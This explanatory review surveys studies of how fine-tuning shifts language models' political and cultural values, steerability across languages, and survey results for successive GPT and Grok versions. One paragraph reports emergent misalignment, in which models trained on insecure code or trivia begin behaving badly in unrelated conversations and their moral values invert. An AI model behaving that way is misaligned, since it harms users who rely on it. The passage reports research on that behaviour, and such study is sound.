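A second round of SFT, on data that was between 40% and 60% Democratic, brought all 11 Llama versions back to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed data with a clear majority from the other party. Balance was hardest to restore on training paths that combined DPO and GRPO. After SFT, DPO and then GRPO, four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions could not reach equal agreement under any final data mixture.

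The learning rate for SFT was 40 times as high as for DPO and GRPO, so SFT may have overwritten preferences more effectively largely because it changed the weights more. It is therefore too early to conclude that SFT is better at undoing a preference. Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO and SimPO has the same weakness.

Two models with similar scores can also respond differently to further training, depending on how they were trained before. The researchers fine-tuned three-stage versions of Llama on 40 examples with the opposing party's answers. Models that were Democratic after both the first and last stages switched 28% of their Democratic answers, while models that were Republican after the first stage and Democratic after the last switched 83%. When a prompt instead ordered the models to give the opposing answer, both kinds mostly kept their original answers. The models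 that switched most often under this prompt had been neutral after their first stage. A survey of default answers would not have revealed these differences, so a developer could apply the same small update to two apparently similar models and cause a large shift in values in only one.

Preferences also passed from teacher models to student models, but the effect was small. For each experiment, the team chose two teachers with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained a separate student on each teacher's answers. The teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 63 percentage points on covered questions. The students' scores differed by 5.6 points for OLMo-2-1B, 3.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With at most 100 questions per test, gaps of this size would be hard to detect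 in any single student.

A bias towards certain option numbers could help explain this result as well. On the common-sense test, paired teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1", and a student could have learned this bias. It can't easily explain the transfer through mathematics problems, for which the teachers wrote out full solutions.

### Losing the ability to express other views

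A shift in default answers might be acceptable if users could still get another point of view by asking for it. Dierking and colleagues therefore measured steerability throughout training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and researchers reviewed. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite ends, or "poles", of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, a traveller can fix the itinerary in advance (high uncertainty avoidance) or leave it open (low uncertainty avoidance).

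The team trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole of each dimension, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on all three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and training with a reward model on Llama-3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

They then tested each model's default answers, its steerability and whether it could recognize the two poles. In the steering test, they described one pole as a principle in the prompt and told the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow both poles. In the recognition test, the model had to identify which of the two answers expressed the pole described. They presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, which avoids much of the problem in the mixed-opinion experiment.

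They also removed the options and had another model rate the free-text answers from 1 to 7. In the table, a default score of 4 means the answers were balanced, and 7 means they were fully on the trained side. A steering score of 7 means the model followed the instruction completely.

| Llama-3.1 | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
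| Questions on which it could be steered both ways | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions on which it recognised both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default score | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: steering score | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The models applied the new default to topics left out of training, choosing the trained side 99% of the time on both work and family questions. A company that trained a model to favour individual choice in questions about leisure could therefore also change the model's answers about caring for parents.

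Steerability fell early in training. After 48 of more than 1,300 steps, Llama could be steered both ways on 27% of the questions. The loss was much smaller in free text. When the researchers told the trained models to argue for the opposing side, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of the scale. Models that almost never chose the opposing option from a list could often still argue for it in free text. Multiple-choice tests would therefore overstate the loss for most users, at least until training has gone on for a long time.

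Training can shift a model's default answers without making it less steerable. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely to the trained side at every setting. The model remained steerable on more than 80% of the questions with the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model, but on fewer than 25% with the weakest. The pattern was less consistent for Llama-3.1 trained with a reward model. In free text, its steerability fell with longer training, and the models with the weakest penalty were more steerable than some with a stronger one.

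#### Whether the model cannot or will not

A model that fails to give the opposing answer may be unable to identify it, or may identify it and still give the trained one. In most of the failures, the model also failed the recognition test. The researchers then trained the one-sided Llama models only on recognition questions, which asked which answer matched which pole. Steerability returned to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of the questions.

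This result suggests that developers can restore steerability without giving up the default they wanted. However, the recognition and steering prompts were worded very similarly, so the models may have transferred a skill from one to the other. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that a lack of recognition had made the models hard to steer. The repair also had side effects. One model, trained towards short-term orientation, kept its trained default on only 35% of the questions, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

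A second experiment, with questions from Pew surveys, fits less well with the explanation that steerability depends mainly on recognition. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability on political questions fell from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

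Dierking and colleagues caution that their set-up does not describe deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many objectives and values. A commercial model might learn individualist answers from some examples, deferential ones from others, and a general habit of following instructions from many more. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what one-sided training can do than of how training has changed the values of any deployed model.

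### Cultural fine-tuning and the loss of variety

Developers sometimes fine-tune models on survey data from many countries so that they can represent more cultures. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) examined whether this works, using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. The training data came from 20 people per country and the test data from 80 others. Each prompt gave the model a persona with a country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, so the experiment measures how well the model can be steered rather than its default answers.

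Their alignment score is the average similarity, from 0 to 100, between a model's answer and that of the real person it was asked to represent. When answers are on a scale, a close answer gets partial credit. Their diversity score is the average difference between the answers a model gives when it takes on personas from different countries. The real respondents' diversity score is 37.9.

SFT raised alignment in all six models, from 1.7 points for Gemma-2 to 11.9 points for Mistral. The table shows how variety changed in the models trained on all 14 countries.

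| Model | Diversity, before and after | Answers matching the most common human choice | Different options used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
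| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

After training, the models gave nearly the same answer to each question whichever persona they received, so requests for a Jordanian view and a Uruguayan one would often have produced the same reply. The shared answer wasn't always the most popular one. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly every fine-tuned model always chose "do not trust very much".

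The alignment score rewards some of this flattening. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that answers yes and no in the same proportions as the group is more realistic, but it matches only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, of the time.

The human figure of 37.9 is also hard for a model to match, because it includes differences between individuals that no one could predict from their age, class and country. Zhang and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum, so even a model that had learned each group's opinions perfectly would have given only the most likely answer for each persona. But they used the same setting before fine-tuning, when the models' answers varied much more, so the setting alone can't explain why the variation fell.

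The effect on minorities is less clear than the overall loss of variety. The researchers report that alignment with the Nigerian groups the models represented worst declined across all model families. With the full training data, however, it fell in three models and rose in the other three. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. Alignment fell in all six models only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

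They suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network. Their evidence is that, in most of their tests, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active on the survey questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. This is consistent with their explanation but, as they acknowledge, does not establish it. They tested only SFT, so preference optimisation might have a different effect.

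### Fine-tuning on unrelated material

All of these experiments trained models on opinions or value-laden choices. Most companies that fine-tune a model do so for a narrower purpose, such as teaching it a writing style or a set of product names. But narrow training can also have broad effects. In "emergent misalignment", models trained to write insecure code begin to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Far fewer experiments have measured whether narrow training also changes a model's views on cultural or political questions.

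In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One was trained to answer with teams from coastal American states and the other with teams from the South, each on fewer than 100 examples. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, then asked both for their views on nine political topics, on a scale from 0 to 9.

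Both models' answers changed, but not as expected. The two fine-tuned models mostly resembled each other, and neither moved clearly to the left or the right. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The original model had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned models occasionally gave it a 1. Support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, often dropped from 5 to 0.

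These numbers probably don't represent political positions. When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some replies were nonsense and others contradicted the rating. The southern model once gave gay marriage a rating of 1, then called marriage equality a basic human right. The training may have damaged the models' ability to give consistent answers. Terry also suggests that it taught them to express opinions, since the original model usually began its explanations by denying that it had any. A third model, trained to name a favourite colour or vegetable, would have helped to show whether the focus on sport affected the ratings.

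There is somewhat better evidence that emergent misalignment changes moral values. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The misaligned models' answers moved towards the opposite of each concern, compared with the original models and with models that had received corrective training. The shift was clear in models misaligned by training on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code. The training material therefore affects how far values move, even when none of it is about morality. But these datasets were chosen because they cause misalignment, so the result doesn't show that harmless business data would have the same effect.

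A more systematic approach would train a model on one value at a time and measure all the others. The design of *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) would allow this. The study removed value-related examples from the SFT data, then used DPO to train a separate copy of each base model on each of 49 values, with 4,000 pairs of answers per value. Because all copies of a base model start from the same fine-tuned version, a change in a value that a copy's DPO data did not target would be evidence of spillover.

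## The same model asked in different languages

Even without further training, a model can answer the same question differently in another language. A researcher who tested an old version in English and its successor in Spanish could therefore mistake the effect of the language for a value shift. An update might also change a model's answers in Hindi but not in English, and a test only in English would miss the change.

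### Four reasons for a changed answer

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how justifiable "having casual sex" is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) point out in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that the official translations are not quite equivalent. Translated back into English, the German version refers to "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the Arabic one to sex outside marriage.

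Suppose a model's average answer is 8 to the English question and 4 to the German one. The gap could have four causes:

- The translated wording: the German question describes a more specific kind of behaviour, which the model may rate lower in any language.
- The prompt language: the model may answer differently in German even when the meaning is identical, because it learned from different texts in each language.
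- The reasoning language: a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may raise different considerations in German.
- An implied country: the model may assume that someone who writes in German lives in Germany, and answer accordingly.

A researcher can separate these by changing one thing at a time. In the invented example below, every prompt except the last says that the respondent lives in the United States, so that the German text does not imply another country. We assume that this statement does not change the model's answers in English.

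| Prompt | Average answer | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| English question, reasoning in English | 8.0 | |
| German wording translated into English, reasoning in English | 6.0 | Wording: −2.0 |
| German question, reasoning in English | 5.5 | Prompt language: −0.5 |
| German question, reasoning in German | 4.5 | Reasoning language: −1.0 |
| The same, with no country named | 4.0 | Implied country: −0.5 |

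Half of the gap comes from the wording, so it is not evidence that the model expresses different values in German. The causes may interact, so the exact split could depend on the order of the steps. Arabic would be even harder to analyze, because it is unclear which of the many Arabic-speaking countries the model would assume. The survey also did not ask this question in Egypt, the country that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté paired with Arabic.

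### Question language and reasoning language

Most multilingual tests change the language of the question and of the reasoning together. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied them separately, using English and Chinese. They collected 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote 1,048 scenarios from a Chinese benchmark in the same style. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese scenarios into English. Nine language models, including these two, then judged every story in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

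The outcome is the percentage of stories in which a model judged the writer to be in the wrong, $Y$. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change in $Y$ when the story's language stays the same:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y_{\text{en,zh}} - Y_{\text{en,en}}| + |Y_{\text{zh,zh}} - Y_{\text{zh,en}}|\big)$$

Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, condemned 54.9% of the writers on Reddit when both their stories and its reasoning were in English, and 33.7% when only the reasoning was in Chinese. With Chinese stories, it condemned 57.4% when reasoning in English and 30.9% when reasoning in Chinese. Switching the reasoning from English to Chinese therefore lowered the rate by about 24 points on average, while switching the story's language changed it by less than 3 points in either case.

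Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story's language. Across the nine models, they report average effects of 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story's language on the Reddit posts, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese scenarios. But applying the same formula to their table of each model's verdicts gives 11.3 and 7.2 points on Reddit, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese scenarios. At least one of the tables must contain errors, because the verdicts listed for Grok-4 imply a shift of about 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, while another table shows only 12% of Grok-4's verdicts changing. The reasoning language has the larger average effect in both sets of figures, but "twice" is only a rough estimate.

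That figure also measures only net change. Changing the story's language reversed about 18% of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories, the same share as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese scenarios, changing the story's language reversed 16% of verdicts, compared with 13% for the reasoning language. The reversals caused by the story's language went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Chinese reasoning more often made the models lenient. When only the reasoning language changed, 68% of the reversed verdicts went from guilty to not guilty.

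#### Language or an assumed nationality

The experiment does not separate the effect of language from the fourth cause, an implied country. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which describes a person as well as a language. Some translations also moved the story to China, for example by replacing YouTube clips with videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu.

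The replies suggest that the language mattered. In one Reddit post, a host objects when a visiting couple, who have lost their home to medical debts, shower together. The model sided against the host when everything was in English but with the host when everything was in Chinese, partly on the grounds that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the English post suggests that the family is Chinese.

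Ernie's results suggest the same thing. When told to reason in English about the Chinese scenarios written in Chinese, it never complied, but it condemned 43.6% of the writers, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If it wrote its reasoning in Chinese both times, the difference probably came from the instruction to be a native English speaker. In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language had a smaller effect (5.2 points), though still larger than that of the story's language (3.5 points).

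Li and colleagues tried to remove the assumed identity by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. On 30 stories, the share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. Claude's drop is probably a single story. Language seems to have some effect beyond the assumed identity, but the test is too small to say how much. The length of the reasoning may also matter. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, though part of that gap arises because Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content.

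### Whether translation explains the difference

Li and colleagues argue that translation errors are far too small to explain their results. The argument uses Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If one group averages 6, another averages 5 and the standard deviation is 2, then $d$ is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

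Five language models rated each story in both languages for moral content, such as how much weight the writer gave to loyalty. The average ratings of the originals and translations differed by a $d$ of 0.021 for the Reddit posts and 0.014 for the Chinese scenarios. The researchers compare this bias with "observed effects" above 1.6.

But the effects above 1.6 measure how much more lenient the models were than people, not how much the models' judgments changed with language. On the original English Reddit posts, for example, the models condemned 39.6% of the writers on average and the forum's users condemned 53.6%, which gives a $d$ of 1.64. The difference between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions has a $d$ of −0.64.

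Even 0.64 and 0.021 are not directly comparable, because one depends on how much models vary and the other on how much ratings of stories vary. A small average bias also does not rule out many translation errors. If half the translations made the writer sound worse and half better, the average would hardly change, but many verdicts could.

A better argument is that comparing English with Chinese reasoning on the original English posts involves no translated text, so a poor translation cannot explain that difference. The researchers also retranslated the Reddit posts into Chinese with Google Translate and repeated the experiment with eight models. The reasoning language again had the larger effect, 7.8 points against 3.4 for the language of the post. But most of that gap came from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron, and the two effects were roughly equal in the other five models.

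Translation may still explain part of the overall difference between English and Chinese. In the all-Chinese condition, models condemned 5.6 percentage points fewer Reddit writers with the original translations and 2.6 points fewer with Google's. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with the choice of translator accounting for half the effect or more.

### Moral judgements in six languages

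In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, which makes it possible to check whether the effects seen in English and Chinese are similar in other languages. They translated two English benchmarks, MoralExceptQA (148 scenarios about breaking rules) and ETHICS (more than 130,000 examples), and 6,072 items from the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval. They also used UniMoral, which has 194 items per language, with dilemmas and human judgements from speakers of each language.

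The score is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's judgements match the human ones. On UniMoral, models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese benchmark, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly lower in English, Chinese and Spanish, so asking in Chinese did not bring them closer to the Chinese judgements.

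UniMoral controls for translation, as Farid and colleagues say, but each language has its own dilemmas and judges, so the English items may be easier. The Hindi score also looks more like a failure to do the task than evidence of different values. If the human answers were evenly split between two options, a model that always chose the same one would score 0.33.

After reading 180 of the models' explanations, the researchers grouped the inconsistencies into five types:

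- Framework misfits: a model draws on different ethical theories in different languages. Qwen3.5-27B's explanations mostly weighed consequences in five languages but emphasised duties in Hindi.
- Asymmetric judgements: the same scenario receives opposite verdicts. On the English benchmarks, this happened in 18% of comparisons between English and Spanish.
- Uneven reasoning: some steps, such as considering who is affected, are more common in some languages.
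- Loss of moral signals: explanations in some languages contain fewer words associated with moral concerns.
- Tilted values: the link between moral concerns and verdicts varies by language and only partly resembles the values of its speakers.

These types do not separate a difference in values from a misunderstanding. In one ETHICS item, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break due to overwork. A model accepted this explanation in four languages but rejected it in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing would be pointless. These are reasons to stop, so the model seems to have misread the question.

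### Whether the local language brings answers closer to its speakers

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 survey questions, 39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's survey, to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country. They asked every question 12 times in each of four kinds of prompt, which produced 332,640 responses. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

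The researchers excluded prompts that named no perspective from most of their analysis because the models switched between answering as a person and answering as an AI. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the latter with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. The remaining prompts asked for the view of "a human" in the local language, or of a person of a named nationality in either the local language or English.

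*LLMs and Cultural Values* reports how closely the models' scores on Hofstede's dimensions followed the differences between countries. The table gives the average correlation for four of the six dimensions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Dimension | Local language, "a human" | Local language, nationality named | English, nationality named |
|---|---|---|---|
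| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Changing the language moved answers roughly as much as naming a nationality did, but often in directions unrelated to the values of that language's speakers. Naming the nationality in English matched those values best on all four dimensions. This may be because the models learned much of what they express about other countries from English text, which would also explain some of the stereotypes in their answers. For example, when asked for a Dutch person's ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

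The models varied least, compared with people, on some of the most contested questions. The researchers measured variation between countries as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the justifiability of homosexuality, this was 0.59 among people and 0.10 among models when only the language changed. For casual sex, it was 0.49 among people and 0.17 among models, though the differences in wording may account for some of the 0.17. Whatever the language, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

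Refusal rates also varied by language. When asked for a human's view, GPT-4o gave a usable answer to 99.8% of the English prompts but only 73% of the Russian prompts and 72% of the Farsi prompts. An average over the answered questions would therefore cover a different set of questions in each language.

These findings agree with much of the earlier work. Arora and colleagues found that older models expressed different values in different languages, and that these values had little relation to speakers' survey answers. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova repeated the test in 2024 with the model mT5, and also fine-tuned it to see how its values changed. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the model's values again correlated weakly with people's answers. Fine-tuning strengthened the correlations slightly, particularly when the data was multilingual. The language of the training data can therefore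 affect expressed values, but mT5 is much older than today's assistants, and the result does not show how their post-training would affect each language.

### Whether a new version changes every language equally

An update trained mostly on English data might have weaker or less predictable effects in other languages. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, a 2025 study by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, comes closest to testing this. It compared Gemma models of different sizes and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The prompts, which named no country, asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic. The researchers then checked the share of imagined people in favour against real survey results.

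Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the surveys better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship between language skills and survey match was positive in English, negative in Dutch, and not statistically significant in Danish and Portuguese. A trend across three models is weak evidence, and the Dutch result is particularly hard to interpret because the paper also describes a notable improvement in Dutch with GPT-4o. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skills did.

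Closeness to American values also varied by language. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion. Three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Later OpenAI models showed less of this bias in Danish, but neither model family changed significantly in Portuguese. A developer who checked only one of these languages could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

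*One Model, Many Morals* reports a more extreme contrast between models of different sizes. On the virtue section of ETHICS, four Gemma 4 models scored between 0.92 and 0.98 in English, but in Hindi they scored 0.83, 0.37, 0.86 and 0.36, from smallest to largest. Swings that large probably reflect failures to follow the answer format as well as changes in judgement, and testing only in English would have missed both. With Qwen3.5, by contrast, increasing model size generally improved scores most in Arabic and Hindi.

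Neither study compares two consecutive snapshots of the same product in several languages, so they don't show how evenly a typical update affects different languages. But they do give a reason not to assume that a shift measured in English also occurs in other languages.

### A procedure for comparing versions across languages

The comparison becomes easier if the researcher first measures the shift within each language and only then compares languages. For language $\ell$, the extra shift relative to English is

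$$\delta_\ell = (v_{\text{new},\ell} - v_{\text{old},\ell}) - (v_{\text{new,en}} - v_{\text{old,en}})$$

where $v$ is a version's average answer. Suppose the old version rates casual sex 8 in English and 4 in German, and the new one rates it 8.5 and 6. The shift is 0.5 in English and 2 in German, so $\delta$ is 1.5. The stricter German wording lowers both German scores, and its effect cancels out as long as both versions react to it in the same way. A researcher could carry out the test as follows:

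1. Start with the official survey translations, because people's answers are answers to those wordings. Where the meaning differs from the English, as with casual sex, add a closer translation and report the two separately.
2. Translate the instructions and answer scales once per language and reuse them. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did this so that every question in a language had the same surrounding text.
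3. Have someone who has not seen the original translate each question back into English. This catches changes of meaning, but a fluent back-translation can hide an awkward or unusually harsh phrase.
4. Ask native speakers, preferably from the country whose survey data will serve as the comparison, to check meaning, tone and the order of the scale.
5. Decide whether to name a country and which language the model should reason in, and keep both the same for the two versions. Check which language each version actually used.
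6. Give both versions identical prompts in every language, with several wordings of each question, and calculate the shifts from the prompts that both versions answered. Report refusals and unusable answers by language.
7. Repeat part of the test with a second, independent translation. If $\delta$ changes sign or disappears, the result depends on the translation.

The extra shift is harder to detect than a shift in one language because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. If each shift has a standard error of 0.07, as in the earlier example with 30 paired wordings, $\delta$ has a standard error of about 0.10, assuming the errors are independent. Testing ten languages also requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

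## Value surveys put to successive released versions

Developers of commercial models rarely publish training data or intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders who want to know whether an update shifted a model's values usually have to survey each released version in turn.

### Five versions of GPT on the cultural map

In the first long comparison of this kind, Tao and colleagues put the ten questions behind the cultural map to five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. All five leaned towards self-expression values by similar amounts. They varied more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, but without a trend. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.

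Some of these differences were fairly small. GPT-4-turbo was 0.28 units from Switzerland and GPT-4o was 0.45, so the two models were at most 0.73 units apart. Nguyen and Ahmad moved Mistral-7B much farther than that on a similar map by changing the prompt's tone.

The table shows each model's average distance from 107 countries and territories, first with no country in the prompt and then with an instruction to answer as a person from the country in question.

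| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 0.85 |

GPT-3's figures come from one wording of the prompt rather than ten, because OpenAI discontinued the model before the team began testing the others.

An average distance is a poor measure of a value shift because it doesn't show direction. A model near the middle of the map will be fairly close to most countries, and two models on opposite sides of the middle can have identical averages. GPT-3 and GPT-4o have almost the same average, although GPT-4o's answers were more secular. GPT-3.5-turbo's average of 3.35 stands out, but it shows only that the model was further from most countries.

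Steerability changed more clearly than the models' default answers did. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, GPT-4 and its successors came much closer to that country's answers than the two older models did. The improvement was uneven. The instruction cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 but raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

### ChatGPT and the Political Compass Test

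In early 2025, several news outlets reported that ChatGPT was moving to the political right. Their source was *"Turning Right"?* (2025), in which Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave the Political Compass Test to older and newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*, newer versions of both models were further right on economic and social issues, though both still leaned left overall.

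The researchers controlled the test by using three accounts, keeping the randomness at its default setting and preventing earlier answers from influencing later ones (Hedrih, 2025, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*). They also repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model (Desmarais, 2025, *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*).

These controls make it unlikely that chance or a particular account produced the shift, but they don't make the shift large. The three news reports call it "significant" or "clear" without giving its size in points. With so many repetitions, even a tiny shift would be statistically significant. Suppose each model took the whole test 3,000 times and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.78. The difference between two models would have a standard error of

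$$0.78 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{3000}} \approx 0.02$$

A shift of 0.04 points would then pass the usual threshold, on a scale that runs from −10 to 10.

The standard deviation in this example is that of GPT-3.5's economic score in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study that does report the size of the difference. The team ran the test 100 times on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 and 100 times on one of GPT-4. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

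| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic score | −6.59 | −5.40 |
| Social score | −6.07 | −4.73 |
| "Agree" or "strongly agree" | 37% | 37% |
| "Disagree" or "strongly disagree" | 64% | 63% |
| Either of the two "strongly" options | 31% | 3% |

The difference in bias, which Weber and colleagues called negligible, is small on a 20-point scale but large compared with the variation between runs. If we picked one run of each model at random, GPT-4's would be further right on the economic axis about 91% of the time.

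At least part of the political shift from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 probably reflects milder answers in general. Each model agreed with 37% of the propositions, but GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, almost never chose the "strongly" options. A model that switches from "strongly agree" to "agree" on a left-wing proposition gets a score closer to the centre, and therefore further right, even though it still agrees. GPT-4 also gave milder answers in a personality test with 50 statements, where GPT-3.5 chose the strongest options 29% of the time and GPT-4 never did.

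Milder answers may not explain all of it. The totals would also stay the same if GPT-4 had switched from agreement to disagreement on some propositions and from disagreement to agreement on others. Milder answers would also pull scores towards the middle of the scale, so they cannot explain why its neuroticism score rose from 47% to 67%.

Weber and colleagues also told the models to answer from each quadrant of the political compass. By the scores in their table, GPT-3.5 scored in the requested quadrant in two of four cases and GPT-4 in all four. This agrees with the improvement in steerability that Tao and colleagues found.

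#### Whether later comparisons agree

Four members of the same team worked on *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a longer comparison of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The researchers used several prompts and dated model names, each of which always referred to the same version. Across 4,000 answers, they found clear political shifts, with newer models appearing less left-leaning.

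The result is in the same direction as that of *"Turning Right"?*, which compared older and newer versions of the same model, whereas Aksoy and colleagues compared different generations. Both used questionnaires of political statements, so a growing tendency to give mild answers could have pushed both results to the right. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* argues more generally that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a small part of everyday use.

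*Changing Tunes* is a better check because it uses different questions and includes other companies' models. The researchers wrote 200 questions based on real regulatory changes and put them to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. The models also hedged more over time. Adding qualifications to a left-leaning answer may make it look further right, even if it contains no new right-wing argument.

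The evidence that measured scores have moved to the right is therefore fairly consistent, at least for OpenAI's models. It is much weaker support for the claim that newer models take the conservative side more often.

### Grok under different system prompts

The New York Times used a different design to follow xAI's chatbot Grok through the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's developer interface and added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

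Those prompts contained openly political instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports another new instruction, to assume that media viewpoints were biased. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

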